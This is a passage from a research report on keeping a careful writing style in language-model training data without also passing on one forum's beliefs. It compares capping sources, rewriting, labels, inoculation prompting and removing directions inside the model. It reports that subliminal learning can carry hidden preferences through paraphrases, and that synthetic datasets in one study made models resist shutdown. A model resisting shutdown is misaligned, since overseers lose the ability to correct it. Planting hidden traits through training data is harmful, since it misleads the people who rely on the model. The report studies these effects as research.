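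Differences between the models are a little more informative. Release date had no reliable effect on the estimate. Writing about AI on LessWrong grew quickly after 2021, so newer models might be expected to give higher estimates if it were pushing them towards the forum's view. The lack of a reliable effect is weak evidence against a growing influence from the forum, because developers changed their filters and post-training over the same period. Models released from March 2026 onwards did agree more closely with one another than older ones (a standard deviation of 3.4 points, down from 5.5).

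More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one priced at $16. Kauk treats price as a rough proxy for capability and raises the possibility that better models understand more about what AI systems can do. They may also have memorized more of what people have written about AI risk, including the forum's arguments. Giving models more time to reason barely changed their best guess, although at the maximum setting the upper end of their 90% interval rose by 2.7 points. If the higher estimates came from working through the problem, one might expect extra reasoning to raise them further.

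### OpenAI's goblins

Verbal habits are easier to trace than opinions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. An outside observer might reasonably have blamed a fantasy forum or role-playing stories in the training text.

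OpenAI found the cause in post-training instead. Replies in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other replies. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. It then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage nerdiness favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

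The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of the creatures became more common there during training, they increased by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had also reused some of the models' own answers as fine-tuning examples, which gave later models more mentions of goblins to learn from. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, as well as excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

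This is a company's account of its own product, and it does not include a controlled experiment in which a model trained without the reward did not start mentioning goblins. The evidence fits together well, but it doesn't explain why creature metaphors counted as nerdy in the first place. The association may well have come from pretraining text, in which people who describe themselves as nerds also write about fantasy games. If so, post-training would have made the model use these metaphors habitually.

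Something similar could happen with careful reasoning. A developer might reward answers that sound thoughtful, and the scorer might slightly prefer "I've updated" to "I've changed my mind". Forum vocabulary would then spread through the model's answers even if the developer had never upweighted the forum. An evaluator who counted marked terms would detect the change but could easily attribute it to the wrong stage of training. The goblin example provides no evidence about whether opinions would spread in the same way.

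### Clues that could narrow down the source

OpenAI could solve its puzzle because it had the rewards, the training data and answers from different points in training. Outsiders with only a finished model can establish which position its answers favor, how consistent those answers are across different wordings and whether the next version answers differently. To find out why, they need variation in the training itself.

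Open models offer a partial substitute. A researcher with copies of a model such as Olmo 3 from the end of pretraining, midtraining and post-training could put the same questions to each, though the earliest copies might need an unfinished sentence to complete instead of a question. If an estimate rose during midtraining, that would suggest the selected text caused the increase, while a rise only afterwards would suggest the assistant training did. Kauk suggests a more direct test in which the published estimates are withheld from training to see whether the models' answers persist.

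Questions on other subjects would also help, because LessWrong's users hold several views that have little to do with AI. In the 2024 survey, the median user gave a 50% chance to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. About 62% leaned towards consequentialism, the moral theory that judges actions by their results, and 5% had signed up, or nearly so, for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. If a new version of a model became more worried about AI and also moved towards the forum's views on these subjects, published polls about AI risk would not explain the change well. If only its views on AI changed, polls or news coverage would be a simpler explanation.

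Even if a model's opinions shifted on all of these subjects, that would not establish source inference. LessWrong's archive discusses quantum mechanics, ethics and cryonics at length, so the model could have learned each opinion from posts that state it.

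## Trials of ways to separate style from content

It is hard to trace an opinion in a trained model back to the text that caused it, so a developer who wants careful habits without a community's beliefs is better off intervening before training ends. The developer can choose different training text, rewrite it, label it, limit what the model learns from it, or dilute it with other text. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as reducing toxic output or imitating novelists, so their results are only indirect evidence about careful prose.

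An invented forum post gives the methods something to work on:

> Epistemic status: moderately confident. I've updated towards AI companies automating most of their own research by 2032. In the one survey I trust, engineers said AI wrote half of their code. The steelman of the other side is that writing code was never the bottleneck. I'd put 60% on it, and if it happens, I expect us to lose control of the result.

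The developer would like a model to learn from the evidence, the objection and the 60% figure. The jargon is harmless in itself but shows which forum the post came from. The last clause states a belief that is more common on the forum than among AI researchers, and the post gives no reason for it.

### Capping sources and adding careful dissent

A cap limits how much of the text on each subject can come from one source. In the earlier example of a filter that favours one community, the community wrote 3,000 of the 4,900 selected documents on AI risk. With a cap of 20%, the developer would keep all 1,900 documents by outsiders and 475 of the community's, chosen at random. The share of documents that express belief B would fall from 57% to 32%. The invented post would have about a one in six chance of being kept, in which case the model would be trained on the whole post, including its last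 clause.

The cap also removes more than half of the careful text on the subject. To get back to 4,900 documents, the developer would need 3,920 by outsiders. This would mean either using each of the outsiders' accepted documents about twice or loosening the filter to pass 4% of outsiders' documents instead of 2%.

Nobody seems to have tested a cap on a single source. The closest evidence comes from Wettig and colleagues, who set quotas for 576 combinations of subject and format, then applied a quality filter separately within each one. Adding the quotas raised the average test score from 54.2 to 56.2 with the FineWeb-Edu filter and from 55.1 to 56.1 with DCLM-fasttext, so quotas need not make a model less capable. But the team had tuned the quotas to two of the nine tests, and quotas chosen to balance opinions might not bring the same gain.

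Sorting text by source is harder than sorting it by subject. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, the team found about 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million smaller ones. A developer can easily limit how much text comes from a forum, because it has one address, but its members' personal blogs are scattered among the millions of smaller domains. A classifier that recognises the community's prose could find many of these blogs, but it would probably also flag outsiders who write in the same careful way, whose text the developer needs most.

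Adding careful text that reaches the opposite conclusion directly targets the link between style and belief. After the cap, about 930 careful documents that reject B would lower B's share of text on the subject to 23%, the level before filtering. Without the cap, it would take about 7,200. Capping first therefore makes sense, especially since careful documents that reject B are scarce. A developer could generate more with a language model, but weak synthetic arguments might teach the model being trained that people who reject B argue badly.

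In experiments by Wu and colleagues, opposing text weakened the intended belief more than neutral text did. They did not look at whether a style of writing survived.

A worse problem is that the developer has to decide which conclusions to oppose. If B is true, 930 well-written documents against it will teach the model something false. The developer could instead vary the evidence and let the conclusion follow. A second version of the invented post could cite a survey in which AI wrote half of the code but research went no faster, and its author could give 20% instead of 60%. Over many such pairs, careful prose would no longer be paired with one answer, and the model would have to use the evidence to predict the number. This is more work than collecting sceptical essays, and somebody still has to judge what number each set of facts supports.

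### Rewriting text into another style

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had an off-the-shelf chat model paraphrase web pages in set styles, such as "like Wikipedia" or question-and-answer. They then pretrained models on both the paraphrases and real web text. They attributed the resulting gains partly to the paraphrases' mix of styles, which was closer to that of the tests, and partly to the paraphrases being of higher quality than raw web pages.

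A developer could use rewriting to strip the jargon from forum posts. The invented post would become:

> I'm moderately confident that AI companies will automate most of their own research by 2032, which I used to doubt. In the one survey I trust, engineers said AI wrote half of their code. The best objection is that writing code was never what held research back. I put the chance at 60%, and if it happens, I expect us to lose control of the result.

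Stripping jargon from the posts would keep a model from picking up the forum's vocabulary, but it would leave all the reasoning habits intact and do little about opinions that the posts state outright. It might not hide the source either, since Mansour and Heckel's classifier could still tell where most rewritten passages came from.

The alternative is to rewrite pages by many different authors in a careful style, so that the opinions come from the web at large. This deals with the community's beliefs more directly but is much harder for the rewriter. A news page claiming that a new battery will double the range of electric cars may contain no doubts for the rewriter to bring out. If the developer tells the rewriter to be careful anyway, it has to invent a doubt, and may well produce what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy. The method seems safer on pages that already contain evidence for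 and against their claims.

Later projects differ mainly in how closely they keep to the original text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, to identify a page's purpose and how the page could serve it better, then write an improved version. This preserves meaning less closely than Wikipedia-style paraphrasing and sometimes changes the content significantly. *RePro* (2025) instead trains the rewriter with rewards for keeping the original's meaning, structure and length.

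*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compared a rewriter trained to be faithful with the same model before that training. The untrained model's rewrites retained only 42.2% of the original text's range of meanings, by the paper's measure. They were also more predictable than the original and missed its long tail of unusual passages. Faithfulness training brought the rewrites much closer to the original, but a smaller gap remained. Minority views argued in unusual ways are probably more common in that tail, so a careless rewrite could remove the variety that the developer wanted from outside authors.

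None of these projects aimed to teach careful reasoning, but *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) has a useful design. It trains models on a fixed 10 billion tokens of Portuguese text and varies both the quality of the original pages and whether a model has rewritten them, which separates the two effects. A study of careful prose could likewise compare each combination of forum or non-forum authors and original or rewritten text.

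### Whether the rewriter adds views of its own

Models change the slant of what they edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and machine revisions of essays about self-driving cars. Human revisions usually changed the amount of emotional language in any category by less than 5%. Machine revisions increased positive language by 37% to 54% and words associated with trust by 17% to 53%. They also increased negative language by 24% to 38%. In one example, the model dropped the drawbacks of self-driving cars, so the essay was no longer a fair account.

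Models also shorten arguments when they rewrite them. *CLEAR* (2025) found that argumentative texts shrank by an average of about 5% to 37%, depending on the model. Objections and qualifications are easy to cut because the main claim still reads well without them.

Spot checks by people may not settle whether a rewrite has changed the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models were instructed to polish claims while preserving their meaning. Annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. If one person checked 200 rewrites, a developer might therefore get a reasonable estimate of the error rate but not learn which documents to remove.

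Even a faithful paraphrase can carry a preference that no reader would find in it. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models that favoured a particular animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. The researchers fine-tuned students on the paraphrases, then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

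| Teacher's favourite animal | Rise in the student's preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The comparison students were trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher, so paraphrasing alone doesn't explain the rise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the effect with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B, using paraphrased instructions and answers. It traced the transfer to a single steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that pushes its answers towards tigers.

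Researchers had deliberately given these teachers a strong preference, and most of the effects were still small. A rewriter's ordinary view of AI risk is much weaker than the teachers' preference for dolphins, and nobody has shown that it would transfer in the same way. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, so a developer should use a rewriter from a different model family. Using several unrelated rewriters would also keep any one model's slant from affecting the whole corpus.

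### Whether doubt survives the rewrite

A model can add or remove hedges on request when it rewrites text. For an experiment on bias in automated peer review, *Style over Substance?* (2026) had a model rewrite scientific papers to sound more or less confident while keeping the evidence and the scope of the claims the same. The more confident versions contained substantially more strengthening words and fewer hedges per 1,000 words. A model that can do this may also remove some hedges when the instructions don't mention them. A reward for preserving meaning may not prevent this, because deleting "probably" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

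Rewriting the invented post could remove the doubt it expresses. A rewriter aiming for an encyclopaedic tone might turn it into "AI companies are expected to automate most of their research by 2032, although some argue that coding is not the main constraint." That version keeps the objection but omits the 60%, the change of mind and the admission that the evidence is one survey.

One remedy is to handle expressions of doubt separately from the rest of the text. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a rewriting step that could be adapted for this. A model is instructed to remove any expressions of uncertainty from a sentence, then insert hedges from a supplied list to match a given level of confidence, without changing the facts. A developer could first record how confident the author was in each claim, then have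 the rewriter change the style, and finally restore the recorded confidence in plain words. A program could check that each number and hedge in the original has a counterpart in the rewrite.

Even a perfect rewrite would only preserve the author's level of confidence, which may be wrong for the model, so it would not replace training against known outcomes.

### Labels for sources, habits and beliefs

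Labelling adds a marker before each passage to show what kind of text follows, and leaves the passage itself unchanged. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored pretraining text for faults such as toxicity and put one marker before good passages and another before bad ones. The model trained on both, and the researchers then started its output with the good marker. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. A developer could instead score text for honest, careful reasoning and start every answer with the good marker.

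Other labels name the text's source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address, such as Wikipedia's, in front of its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out in a final phase so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary pretraining on standard tests with 33% less data. Putting Wikipedia's address in front of a prompt made harmful output less common, so the model had evidently connected the address with a way of writing.

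A source label on training texts could lead a model to link a community's beliefs to the label instead of to careful style. If the label identifies a text as coming from the forum, the style adds no information about who wrote it, so the model is less likely to connect the style itself with belief B. The invented corpus from the start of this report, with 1,000 community texts among 100,000, shows what an ideal predictor would learn from different labels.

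| Labels in front of the text | Share in careful style | Share of careful texts that express B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 40% |
| "Forum" | 50% | 80% |
| "Not forum" | 1% | 20% |
| "Careful" | 100% | 40% |
| "Careful" and "not forum" | 100% | 20% |

With source labels alone, a developer who asked for "not forum" text would get rid of the excess of B but also lose much of the careful style, because both are more common on the forum. A label for care alone, like the marker used by Korbak and colleagues, keeps the careful style but leaves B as common as before, so separating the two requires both labels.

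The combination works because 990 careful texts in this corpus come from outside the forum. Without them, the model would have no training examples labelled both "careful" and "not forum" and would have to extrapolate what such a text might contain. Labelling mistakes also weaken it. If 100 of the forum members' 500 careful texts appeared on personal blogs and were labelled "not forum", the last figure in the table would rise from 20% to about 26%.

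The invented post would get both the "forum" and the "careful" labels, and the model would be trained on all of it. If the method worked, the model would associate the expectation of losing control with "forum" and the habit of giving a percentage with "careful". A final training phase without labels, like the one Gao and colleagues used, could partly undo this separation if it included forum posts, so the developer would do better to use other careful text in that phase.

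Inoculation prompting is a related method for fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to the training examples an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removed it for testing. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. They propose that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

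Training text that combines careful prose with an unwanted belief presents the same problem as text that combines capital letters with unwanted Spanish. To separate the two, a developer could train on forum-style answers under an instruction such as "You expect people to lose control of AI", then omit the instruction when the model is used. The wording would matter a lot, because "You are a member of a rationalist forum" accounts for the hedges and percentages as well as the belief, so the model might drop all of them when the instruction is removed.

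The method also requires the developer to know which beliefs to name. An instruction about losing control of AI does not obviously protect against the forum's views on quantum mechanics or cryonics. Beliefs are also less sharply defined than languages. It is easy to tell whether an answer is in Spanish, but a slightly higher estimate of AI risk could remain unnoticed.

### Removing content inside the model

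Some methods restrict what the model can use while it learns, without changing the text or its labels. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, tried to teach models an author's style without the author's usual subjects. In their method, EDITORS, a language model first rewrites each training passage as plain statements that keep the people, events and claims but drop the author's style. The researchers then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, on these statements. Because the statements contain little style, the directions in the model's internal activity that the adapter relies on most should represent content.

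The next step removes those directions. Let $V$ be a matrix whose columns are the $k$ most important content directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For internal activity $x$, the model receives

$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

which is what remains of $x$ after taking away the part that lies along the content directions. The researchers discard the content adapter and train a new one on the author's original passages, with the content directions still removed. In use, the same directions stay removed.

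Researchers tested EDITORS on 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of older books. Each model had to write in an author's style about a situation the researchers specified, such as a stranded group working together to survive. The table compares EDITORS with ordinary fine-tuning on the author's books and with GPT-4 given instructions.

| Method | Similarity to the author's style | Follows the specified content | Overlap with the author's own text |
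|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to GPT-4 | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, EDITORS captured more of the style, followed the specified content better and copied less. Raising the number of directions removed, $k$, from 4 to 16 increased the score for following the content from 54.7 to 69.5 and changed the style score only modestly. But the content score fell to 39.2, with almost no change in style, when EDITORS started from an adapter that had already trained briefly on the original passages.

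The scores come from automatic judges. Four of the six programs that judged style were built with EDITORS, although all six ranked the methods consistently. Wang and colleagues had no real passages in which different authors express the same content, which would have allowed a more direct test. A model that follows a requested plot may still include an author's opinions, and the researchers didn't ask the models about their beliefs.

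A small example shows two ways the method could fail on forum text. Suppose the content direction is $(1, 0)$, the habit of hedging is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a belief about AI risk is $(0.2, 0.98)$. Removing the content direction leaves $(0, 0.8)$ of the habit and $(0, 0.98)$ of the belief. The habit loses a fifth of its strength and the belief loses almost none, although the developer would want to keep the habit and remove the belief. The outcome depends on how the model represents each of them, and a high score for following content would not reveal either failure.

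What counts as style also depends on the examples. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, tested two published tools that turn a text into numbers meant to describe only its style. The test sentences praised or criticised either a food or a drink. A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell food from drink with 96% or 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

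They then trained their own system to split a text's numerical summary into a content part and a style part. Texts with the same content should get similar content parts, texts with the same style should get similar style parts, and the two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original summary. This worked almost perfectly on the food and drink sentences, where using the style part to tell food from drink gave only 52% accuracy.

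The system failed on 20,000 news headlines. A language model had made the same-style pairs by writing new headlines about universities that kept each original's grammatical structure, so the system learned to treat style as mostly grammatical structure. When it tried to put a headline about West Australians' plentiful lettuce into another headline's style, it produced "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians." The failure is specific to these examples and doesn't prove that style can't be separated from content. But a developer who made pairs of "equally careful" texts by matching their hedges could end up with a system that recognises hedges but no other feature of careful reasoning.

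The researchers prove that perfect scores on all three training goals would completely separate content from style. Their proof assumes that content and style vary independently, so that any content can occur in any style. A corpus doesn't meet this assumption when nearly all the careful writing on a subject comes from people who agree. Adding careful dissent therefore improves the training mixture and also provides data that methods that act on the model need.

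### Diluting with generic text

The simplest remedy is to mix in ordinary text. In the economics experiments of *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, adding an equal amount of generic assistant data halved the left-leaning shift, but the shift remained statistically significant on all ten other subjects. The right-leaning shift remained significant on only two of the ten.

It is unclear why the results differ so much. Generic assistant answers may lean slightly left, and so would counteract a right-leaning training set and partly reinforce a left-leaning one. The team tried only one ratio and one kind of generic data, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, generic text can itself shift a model's politics, and a developer should measure the effect of that text alone.

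Diluting the forum text to half its share presumably also weakens the careful use of evidence it teaches, along with its opinions. The experiment did not check whether the academic style weakened less than the slant. Mixing in careful text about cooking, medicine or local history should preserve more of the habit than mixing in ordinary chat.

Mixing in an equal share of other material may not be enough to keep a model from adopting beliefs that the text states directly. The models in Slocum and colleagues' study adopted most of the false claims despite an equal share of ordinary web pages, presumably because those pages did not contradict the claims. Dilution should work better when some of the added text discusses the same subject and contradicts the claims.

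### Predicting side effects before training

All these methods are easier to apply if the developer knows which beliefs to look for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models can predict a dataset's side effects by reading it. It used small synthetic datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways, such as making it resist shutdown or write as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

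In the main test, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples from each dataset and chose which one of eight listed behaviours they expected it to cause. Many datasets caused several of these behaviours, and the team accepted any of them as correct, so random guessing would have succeeded half the time. The table also shows the results when only each dataset's intended behaviour counted as correct.

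| Who predicted | Any behaviour that the dataset caused | The intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| A frontier model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 86% | 57% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so always predicting this would have been more accurate than the researchers' predictions. Most of the model's correct answers beyond the intended behaviours were predictions of increased shutdown resistance. The 57% is better evidence that the model could detect something in the data that the researchers missed. Larger models did not always predict better than smaller ones.

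The researchers' accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some idea of when they were guessing. Their task was unusually hard because Ye and colleagues had looked for datasets with surprising effects. Nobody has hidden anything in a forum archive, so its effects may be easier to foresee. But a developer would not have a list of eight possibilities to choose from. When an AI auditor had to name four possible side effects in its own words, none matched the intended one for 19% of the datasets in the whole collection.

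A developer could give a frontier model a few hundred passages from a high-virtue corpus and ask which opinions might shift after training. The answers would be a useful list of things to test and could supply the beliefs to name in an inoculation prompt, but they would not replace the tests. A single trial run could also miss a side effect, since some of the datasets in the study did not produce the same one when the team trained on them again.

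### Which doubts deserve mention

A deeper objection is that some content can't be separated from careful reasoning, because choosing which doubts to mention is a judgement about the subject. In the invented post, the author raises one objection, that writing code was never the bottleneck. An equally honest writer might have asked who paid for the survey, or whether chips will run short. The author also gives a probability for automated research but hardly defends the claim that people would then lose control, perhaps because few readers on the forum would dispute it. A model that learned from this author when to raise doubts would also learn what the community takes for granted.

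None of the methods above would detect this. Removing the jargon doesn't change which claims the post doubts, and neither does a rewrite that keeps every hedge. A label can't identify objections the post omits, even if it marks the post as careful.

Selection alone can make true text misleading. One training set in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* consisted of 50 answers promoting dietary supplements. Every claim had research support and every dose was within the range studied, but the answers emphasised whatever favoured the product. After GPT-4.1 was trained on them, its average score for resisting dangerous delusions and plans fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The answers also had the confident tone of advertising, which may account for some of the fall.

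Even a single hedge can be hard to classify as style or content. "The limit may reduce injuries" and "the limit reduces injuries" differ by one word but make different claims. Wibisono and Wang note a similar disagreement about sentiment, which some researchers treat as style although changing it can reverse a text's meaning. They conclude that the right way to divide style from content depends on the purpose.

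The best reply is that choosing which doubts to mention takes judgement, but the judgement need not come from one community. A developer could show the same claim to ten careful writers who disagree about AI and ask each to list the doubts a fair account should mention. If nine of them question the survey, that doubt belongs in any careful treatment. If only the forum members don't ask whether people would really lose control, the omission is part of their community's outlook, and the developer can add the missing doubt before training. Much of careful reasoning needs less judgement than this. People with opposite views can usually agree on whether a writer has reported a source accurately, or whether an opponent would accept a summary of their position.

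For questions whose answers eventually become known, outcomes provide a further check. A forecaster who habitually ignores weak surveys will make worse predictions than one who gives them less weight, and a developer can see which doubts went with better forecasts. Claims about losing control of AI have no such record, so the choice of writers would matter most there. Someone has to decide who counts as careful and how much disagreement to include, and that decision will also reflect a view of the subject. But a developer can publish the list of writers and the doubts each one raised, so that people who think the selection is unfair can say whose doubts are missing.
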